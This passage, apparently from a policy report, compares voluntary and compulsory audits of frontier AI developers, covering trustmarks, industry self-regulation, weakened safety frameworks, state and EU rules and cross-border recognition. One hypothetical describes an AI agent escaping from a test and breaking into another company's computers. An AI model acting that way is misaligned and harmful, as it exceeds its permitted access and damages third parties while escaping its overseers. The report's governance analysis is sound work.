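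Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The gap remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe has a point. Its rules for the seal didn't restrict junk mail or bundled spyware, so some of the 50 sites may not have broken any. But a visitor who saw the seal on a sign-up form would probably have expected it to rule out spyware.

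TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, since it earned a fee for each site it certified and nothing for those it rejected. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. As the membership grew, the share of untrustworthy sites rose from none of the 28 on the January 1998 list to 3.4% of those on the January 2006 list, although Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

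A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy, but that number is too small to rule out chance. BBBOnLine approved sites slowly, few applied, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants. If a voluntary scheme raises its standards, the members that most need examining may leave.

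If buyers learned quickly that a seal meant little, companies would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe survived because some users learned slowly, so later members benefited from the first members' good reputation.

The FTC (2015) concluded a case against TRUSTe for deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had promised to recertify its members every year, but the FTC alleged that it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe said this was less than 10% of its recertifications, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. It paid $200,000, or at most $200 for each missed review. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that advocacy groups called this "far too low to deter future violations". The FTC answered that the sum was a significant portion of what clients had paid TRUSTe for the missing reviews. But giving back part of the fee does little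 to discourage an assessor from skipping reviews, especially if it can go seven years without getting caught.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a company could have achieved by using less office paper.

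Members assessed their own progress every year. The association could expel those that persistently broke the rules, but had never done so by the time of the main study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used mandatory government reports from 3,606 plants, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of production. Companies that were dirty for their sector were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, but this difference was not statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme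 didn't speed up members' improvement.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen falling pollution and might have credited Responsible Care. AI schemes will have the same problem if they report only on developers that join.

From 2005, the association required its members to obtain third-party certification. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions, on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found no significant effect on accidents either. Like ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, these certificates covered management systems, so a plant could be certified without polluting less.

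*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that Responsible Care reduced accidents. This may be because a company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, whereas most of the harm from its pollution falls on its neighbours. If so, voluntary AI schemes should work better against failures that embarrass the developer or lose it money, such as a stolen model, than against harms that fall mostly on other people.

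### A voluntary scheme with a regulator behind it

American nuclear power companies had more success. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which assesses its members' plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His evidence is a detailed case study with no comparison group of plants outside the scheme.

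Unlike Responsible Care, INPO could report a bad member to a regulator with the power to shut down its plant. Twice, it gave a critical assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". INPO also had fewer companies to watch, and regulation limited the competition among them.

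Other voluntary environmental programmes have relied on government power. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe one in which companies certified as "clean" could delay inspections and possible fines. Regulators in Japan and Europe have used the threat of stricter rules to get companies to join. Andrew King later argued, in Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes combine outside pressure with impartial evaluation, often by third parties. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests that third-party evaluation achieves little without outside pressure.

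### Did AI companies keep their promises?

In 2023, the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, including testing models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on public evidence that it had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

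The companies did worst on securing model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private, so a low score doesn't prove that it broke its promise. High scores can mislead too, because many of the 14 companies that got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images made no models that produce either.

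Some of the promises were too vague to score reliably. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment and what they changed because they had signed. Unless companies report those changes, nobody can tell whether signing had any effect.

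At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and 12 have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded these frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding, and people from SaferAI, the graders' own organisation, helped to write them, so the low totals are less informative than the specific gaps in the frameworks.

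Several of those gaps concern outside checks. None of the 12 companies promised to let external evaluators report without interference. Seven did not mention internal audits. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance, the best result on that criterion. Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews, but only of whether it followed its procedures.

Stelling and colleagues point out that a company far from the frontier can publish ambitious commitments more easily, because it faces less pressure to carry them out. The signalling model implies the same thing. A company that promises to stop at a dangerous threshold gives up almost nothing until one of its AI models gets close to it, so careful and careless companies can sign equally easily, and buyers learn little from the signature.

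### Staying out and joining selectively

Meta refused to sign the European Union's Code of Practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but when a scheme has no law behind it, a company that stays out doesn't have to explain itself to anyone.

Meta later signed the White House Accord, which demands much less, and xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European code. A developer can join the easiest scheme and still call itself a signatory. Choosing an easier scheme doesn't prove that a company is careless, since Kaplan's objection may have been sincere. But buyers should compare what each scheme requires before they count signatures.

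### Rewriting the rules

A company can also stay in a scheme and weaken its own commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. The February version committed the company to external tests of its safeguards and said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. The August version dropped the commitment to external tests and said only that xAI "may" notify law enforcement.

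Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 2.0 set one threshold at AI that made AI research progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. If every developer reasoned that way, each could justify a small increase in risk by pointing to the others, and the total increase could be large.

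Some of these changes may have corrected poor drafting, and neither company necessarily changed what it did in practice. But Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders had little basis for judging them. An auditor who checks only the current version would find that the company complied. California's 30-day rule makes weakening a framework more visible but doesn't prevent it.

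### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made a bigger change and explained it much more fully. According to GovAI, its earlier policy specified the safeguards needed at each level of capability and committed the company to pause development if it could not keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic would no longer hold back a model on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

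Anthropic said that more than two years of experience had shown it the benefits and shortcomings of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on, the world could end up less safe. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company also acknowledged that its policy had not produced a consensus on how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had acted slowly. In thezvi's view, Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

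The competition argument is plausible, and Anthropic had warned in the old policy that it might revise its main commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But outsiders shouldn't rely on such a pledge, because the incentive to abandon it can be large. Suppose a three-month pause cost a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue 5% of that quarter's sales. It would lose $250 million, or 25 times what the trustmark in the earlier example was worth, so the threat of losing the mark would not deter it from breaking or rewriting its promise.

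### Keeping the law away

Companies sometimes create voluntary schemes to avoid legislation. According to Edelman, TRUSTe's founding companies preferred private certification to the privacy rules the FTC was threatening to impose. In 1999, the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. The same year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had co-founded TRUSTe, told the FTC that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that companies cooperate in this way because failing to self-regulate often hurts the whole industry.

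In AI, voluntary frameworks have not prevented legislation. thezvi credits Anthropic's policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then wrote the idea into law. However, SB 53 let developers choose their own thresholds, as they had under their voluntary frameworks. Industry practice may therefore have made a law both easier to pass and less demanding. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act could now cite the White House Accord as a reason to wait.

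### What voluntary schemes do well

The clearest advantage of voluntary schemes is speed. The first companies made their White House commitments in July 2023, about two and a half years before SB 53 took effect. They also let companies try different approaches before legislators choose one. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. A regulator could use those examples to answer a developer that calls a requirement impractical.

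Voluntary schemes may also encourage candour. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had completed evaluations late, when no law penalised the lapse. California and Illinois penalise developers for breaking their frameworks, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Legislators can reduce that problem by requiring frameworks to include minimum commitments.

### Does compulsion work better?

A compulsory audit stops careless developers from staying out, but it doesn't stop them from cheating, as the court-ordered pollution audits in Gujarat showed.

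| | Weak checks or sanctions | Stronger checks or sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | TRUSTe: sites with the seal were twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Responsible Care: members cut pollution no faster than others | INPO: lower accident risk, according to Rees |
| **Compulsory** | Gujarat, old rules: auditors falsely passed 29% of readings | Gujarat, new rules: false passes fell by about 80% |

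These cases come from different industries and measure different things, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes. Still, both schemes in the right-hand column had a regulator that could shut a plant down, and neither voluntary scheme on the left faced a comparable threat.

Matt O'Shaughnessy warns that compulsory assessments invite minimal effort. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants do seem to have cleaned up only enough to avoid the regulator's most severe threats, but average pollution still fell. Minimal compliance is a serious problem if companies only have to produce a document, as was largely the case in Responsible Care, but much less of a problem if they have to reduce the danger.

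The evidence therefore favours compulsory audits for the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe, with surprise checks of the auditors' work and penalties large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue. Voluntary schemes are better suited to trying out new tests and to commitments that go beyond the legal minimum. They could do more if a regulator acted on their findings, as the nuclear regulator did with INPO's. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few enough companies for an overseer to know each one well, but its developers compete much harder than the power companies did.

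Competition also gives careful developers a reason to want mandatory rules. A developer that would lose $250 million by pausing alone would lose far fewer customers if its rivals had to pause under the same conditions. But a law protects the developer only from rivals it covers, and some rivals are in other countries.

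## What happens when schemes in different jurisdictions do not match?

A frontier developer usually sells the same model everywhere, but each jurisdiction decides for itself what the developer must do and who may check it. Their rules can differ in four ways:

- **Duties.** Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, while California and New York require none.
- **Definitions and thresholds.** The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 doesn't cover that model, because its threshold is 10^26.
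- **Who may assess.** From 2029, only registered auditors may sell a covered AI audit in California. Illinois keeps no register, and the EU's Code of Practice lets the developer judge whether its evaluators are qualified.
- **Legal effect.** An audit can be evidence in a Californian lawsuit, whereas in Illinois it fulfils a legal duty. In the EU, an external evaluation helps a developer show that it followed the Code, which creates no presumption of compliance.

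Differences in definitions are the easiest to miss. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone. Signatories to the European Code would have to report a serious breach of this kind within five days, but California's SB 53 may not require a report at all. An auditor's statement that the developer "reported every serious incident" could therefore be true under SB 53 but false under the Code.

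### One developer in four jurisdictions

A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has signed the Code. In 2028, it releases a model above every threshold in California, Illinois, New York and the EU.

| | California | Illinois | New York | EU | What can the developer reuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | Published and reviewed yearly | Published and updated yearly | Published | Full text to the AI Office, covering four named risks | One framework that meets the Code's requirements, plus a public version |
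| **Assessor** | None required | Independent auditor every year | None required | Independent evaluators before release, with two exceptions | Possibly one organisation, but for two different jobs |
| **What the assessor examines** | In an optional audit, controls needed to comply with state law | Compliance and internal controls | Nothing required | The model's capabilities and safeguards | One compliance audit for the states; separate model tests for the EU |
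| **Regular reports** | Risk summaries at release; confidential summaries on internal use | Similar summaries, plus a redacted audit report | Safety disclosures | Model Report, normally by release | Most of the evidence, but not the forms |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | One investigation, with separate reports |

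The schemes overlap considerably. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reporting among the obligations common to California, New York and the EU. But incident reports go to different bodies. An Illinois report goes to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). New York's law creates an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services.

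Most of the work in an Illinois audit would also apply to checking whether the developer complied with California's SB 53, because Illinois copied much of that law. The auditor would have to check the Californian deadlines and recipients separately. The developer could offer the report as evidence in a Californian lawsuit if the audit followed a standard identified under SB 813. New York's regulator could read the report but has no duty to accept it.

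An Illinois auditor's report couldn't replace the European evaluation, because the auditor doesn't have to test the model. The European evaluators' results could help the auditor, though. If the developer promised outside testing before release in its framework, the evaluators' dated report would be good evidence that it kept the promise.

Even if all four jurisdictions required their own $600,000 audit, the total would be $2.4 million, or 0.012% of the developer's revenue. Specialists' time is a more serious constraint, because four overlapping assessments could keep the few groups that test for biological weapons risks from working with other developers.

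Law firms disagree about how well the American laws fit together. Skadden sees an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard. The second description is more accurate for frontier developers, because a company can usually satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each point. This works only if no state forbids what another requires.

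### Recognising another country's accreditation

The oldest way to link schemes is mutual recognition among accreditation bodies. IAF ran the arrangement for certifiers and ILAC ran the one for laboratories and inspection bodies until Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over both in January 2026.

Accreditors that join a mutual recognition arrangement agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. For example, if UKAS, the UK's accreditor, accredits a British certifier, its German counterpart DAkkS accepts that the certifier is as competent as one it accredited itself, so a German customer can rely on the British certificate. Kuch and Kirmes connect this system to the World Trade Organization, whose members want to check products without creating new trade barriers.

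The arrangement binds accreditors, but it doesn't oblige a regulator to accept a foreign certificate. Recognition abroad also doesn't make a certificate against a weak standard any stronger. Because frontier AI still lacks agreed test methods, two accredited laboratories could test the same model for biological risk and get different results without either making a mistake.

California's IVOs are outside this system because a state agency designates them. The agency could still give credit for an international accreditation in its criteria, since SB 813 requires it to consider standards from international auditing and assurance bodies.

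### Agreements between governments

Governments can go further and promise to accept each other's assessments. In 1998, the EU and the United States made such an agreement for six sectors, without either side having to change its rules. A European body could test a product against American rules before export, and an American body could test products against European rules.

The agreement worked for telecommunications equipment, but the part on electrical safety failed, largely because OSHA insisted on approving laboratories itself. The part on drug factories took about two decades to implement. The US and the EU only began relying on each other's inspections in 2017, and the American regulator didn't recognise every EU member state until 2019. They first had to examine each other's inspectorates, which is slow but gives people reason to trust the result.

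The AI Act allows assessors from a country that has a suitable agreement with the EU to work as notified bodies. This would help makers of AI medical devices, for example, more than frontier developers, whose models don't go through notified bodies.

### Equivalence clauses

A legislature can also recognise another jurisdiction's rules in its own law. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules on incident reporting that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then comply by following the federal rules. The clause doesn't apply to audits, and it doesn't recognise the laws of Illinois or the EU.

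SB 813's clause on accepting earlier audits covers only those that "satisfy the requirements of this section", according to the text reproduced by GovBuddy, and that section is about designating IVOs. The clause may spare an assessor from proving its competence twice. It helps developers much less, because they don't need an audit in California.

### Is ISO/IEC 42001 a shared standard?

If several jurisdictions adopted the same standard, one audit could satisfy them all. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI work, is an obvious candidate because certifiers already use it in many countries. However, European standards organisations decided that the AI Act needed its own quality management standard, and they released a draft, prEN 18286, for public comment in October 2025.

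| | ISO/IEC 42001 | prEN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is it for? | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-risk AI systems under the AI Act |
| What is a risk? | Mainly an effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives | Possible harm to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Can a company leave out controls? | Yes, if it explains why | Not where the Act makes them compulsory |
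| What does following it bring in the EU? | Useful evidence, but no presumption | A presumption of conformity for the duties it covers, once the Commission has cited the final version |

The most important difference between ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act is how they assess risk. For a biased hiring tool, the AI Act starts from the harm to the applicant. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company could rate the same tool as a minor risk because it threatens little revenue. The standard does require the company to consider effects on people, so a good auditor would question the rating, but the company still decides how much harm it will tolerate.

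Some of the work would carry over. According to Kuch and Kirmes, auditors follow the same standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, for both kinds of management system. But a notified body must also inspect the particular product's technical documentation, and European accreditors prefer to approve these bodies under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. Neither management system standard contains capability thresholds, so a developer could meet both and still have a lax safety framework.

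### One audit for five medical regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) is the most encouraging precedent. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States tested it from 2014 and put it into full operation in 2017. An approved organisation audits a factory against an international standard, ISO 13485, and each country's additional requirements, and all five regulators can use the report.

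Each regulator still makes its own decision. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the audit in place of a routine inspection but can send its own inspectors if it suspects a problem. The regulators assess the auditing organisations and watch them at work. If an auditor finds very serious failings or signs of fraud, it must alert the regulators within five working days.

Several thousand sites joined the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), partly because Canada made it compulsory for most device manufacturers in 2019. Small companies complained about the cost. The EU takes part only as an observer, although its notified bodies may consider MDSAP reports when they plan their own surveillance audits. The number of sites is evidence that regulators can share an audit, but not that a shared audit catches more dangerous factories than separate ones did.

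The four-jurisdiction developer could use an AI version of this programme, with one evidence file, a common set of checks and a short supplement for each jurisdiction. Medical regulators had an established international standard to build on, but frontier AI has no equivalent. The first shared audits would therefore probably have to focus on whether developers keep their own promises.

### Accredited agents for privacy

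The Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system is closer to a trustmark. Members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of Pacific Rim economies, endorsed it in 2011. Governments that join nominate private "accountability agents", and a joint panel examines them. The agents then certify companies against common privacy requirements and review them every year.

TRUSTe became the first agent in June 2013. The FTC later alleged that TRUSTe had been skipping annual reviews of its own seals until a few months before its approval. The panel had therefore approved an assessor with a serious, undisclosed failing in the kind of work it was about to do internationally. The panel may have had no way of knowing this, which is a good reason for recognition schemes to re-examine assessors' finished work.

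After ten years, the APEC Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system had certified only dozens of companies, perhaps because certification doesn't excuse a company from stricter local law. Some governments do give certification legal effect. Japan accepts it as a basis for sending personal data abroad, but not for data that came from the EU, because the European Commission considered the protection too weak. Recognition between two jurisdictions doesn't automatically extend to a third. Since 2022, a separate Global CBPR Forum has tried to extend the system beyond the Pacific, and it began offering its own certifications in 2025.

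### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The EU and the United States took a bigger risk with Safe Harbor, which did not require an outside assessor to examine a company before it joined. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they declared to the US Commerce Department that they followed the scheme's privacy principles. The FTC could punish false claims.

A 2008 review by the consultancy Galexia found 1,597 organisations on the official list. Of these, 1,109 were current members and only 348 met the most basic requirements. The scheme still continued for another seven years and grew to more than 4,000 companies.

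In October 2015, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in a case brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. The Court held that another country's protection of personal data must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Safe Harbor bound companies but not American authorities, who could still obtain the data, and Europeans had no adequate way to challenge them in court. The Court also held that a Commission decision recognising a foreign scheme could not stop national authorities from investigating complaints.

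Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, with stronger rules and an ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance. The Court struck it down in July 2020 for similar reasons and refused a grace period for the more than 5,300 participating companies. A third arrangement began in 2023, and the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to it in September 2025.

Even a company with perfect privacy practices would have lost its legal basis for transfers, because the problem was American surveillance law. AI certificates could have the same weakness. Suppose the EU agreed to rely on a Californian IVO's report, and a federal order then forced the developer to hide certain models from the IVO. The EU would have no sound basis for relying on the report, even if the IVO were competent and honest.

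MDSAP survived partly because its member regulators only have to share an auditor's evidence, and each still reaches its own conclusion. Under Safe Harbor, by contrast, European authorities were expected to accept conclusions that companies had reached about themselves.

### Too little recognition or too much

When jurisdictions don't recognize each other's schemes, developers repeat work, and regulators may eventually give conflicting orders. For example, the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, while the US government could forbid the developer to send them abroad. The United States planned export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025 and dropped the plan that May. An audit can't resolve such a conflict, so the governments would have to agree on an alternative, such as letting European inspectors examine the model in the United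 States.

If accreditors recognize each other's decisions too readily, a developer can seek out the weakest one. Suppose five accreditors in different jurisdictions accept each other's decisions, and each has an independent 10% chance of being seriously lax. The chance that at least one is lax is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A developer that wants an easy audit needs to find only that one to get a certificate accepted in all five jurisdictions. In the PIP breast implant case, one German assessor's mistaken approval opened the whole European market to a fraudulent French manufacturer.

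A jurisdiction can limit this danger by recognising only some kinds of an accreditor's assessments, re-checking a sample of foreign audits, and keeping the right to suspend recognition immediately. These precautions bring back some of the duplication, but a little is probably worthwhile for rare catastrophes because a second team may notice what the first one missed.

### Will Congress override the states?

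Congress could remove the mismatch within the United States through *pre-emption*, where federal law displaces state law. As of early December 2026, it has not done so for AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to put pre-emption into a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

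In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court could rule on the federal challenge, so the question remains open.

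The main bill is the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, making the federal law a *ceiling* on what states could demand. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, outlined a version with a *floor* instead, under which more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes.

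A ceiling would give developers one set of rules, and a federal licence for IVOs would settle who may assess them. But if the federal standard were too weak, no state could correct it. A floor would let states do so, but someone would have to decide which law is "more protective". For example, the June draft of the wider federal package would have required audits every six months. Illinois requires only one a year, but the public would learn more from it because the developer must publish a redacted report.

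Industry groups stress the cost of a patchwork of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it shows almost nothing about the cost of audits for a dozen frontier developers.

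At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected at the same event to freezing state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and EPIC's director didn't expect one either.

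In the meantime, the states may produce a common standard themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in negotiations over the Illinois law, which makes it easier for them to accept similar laws elsewhere. Any gaps they negotiated into that law could also spread to other states.

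### The call for independent evaluation

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement supported by 20 countries, including their own, and the European Commission. The statement asks companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

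Nearly 30 countries supported the statement by October, according to Finland's foreign ministry (Jefferson Public Radio). But it is not binding, and it doesn't define a qualified evaluator or specify who would approve one. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Even if the signatories agreed on excellent rules for evaluators, they would depend on other governments to apply them where most frontier models are made.

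Britain and France signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. If they do, an assessor in one country could compare its results with those from another before either government had to recognise the other's certificates.

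The declaration is weaker on access. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. OpenAI could plausibly claim that its disputed pilot with Apollo already meets this commitment. The September statement asked for mandatory testing and sufficient access, but no company signed it.

David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, thinks mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic influence to make the largest developers accept common guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework would be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. In August 2026, California aligned the timing of its watermarking requirements for AI-generated content with the EU's. Matching a date is much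 easier than agreeing on how dangerous a model is allowed to be, but jurisdictions could also align their incident forms, audit records and the minimum time evaluators get with a model.
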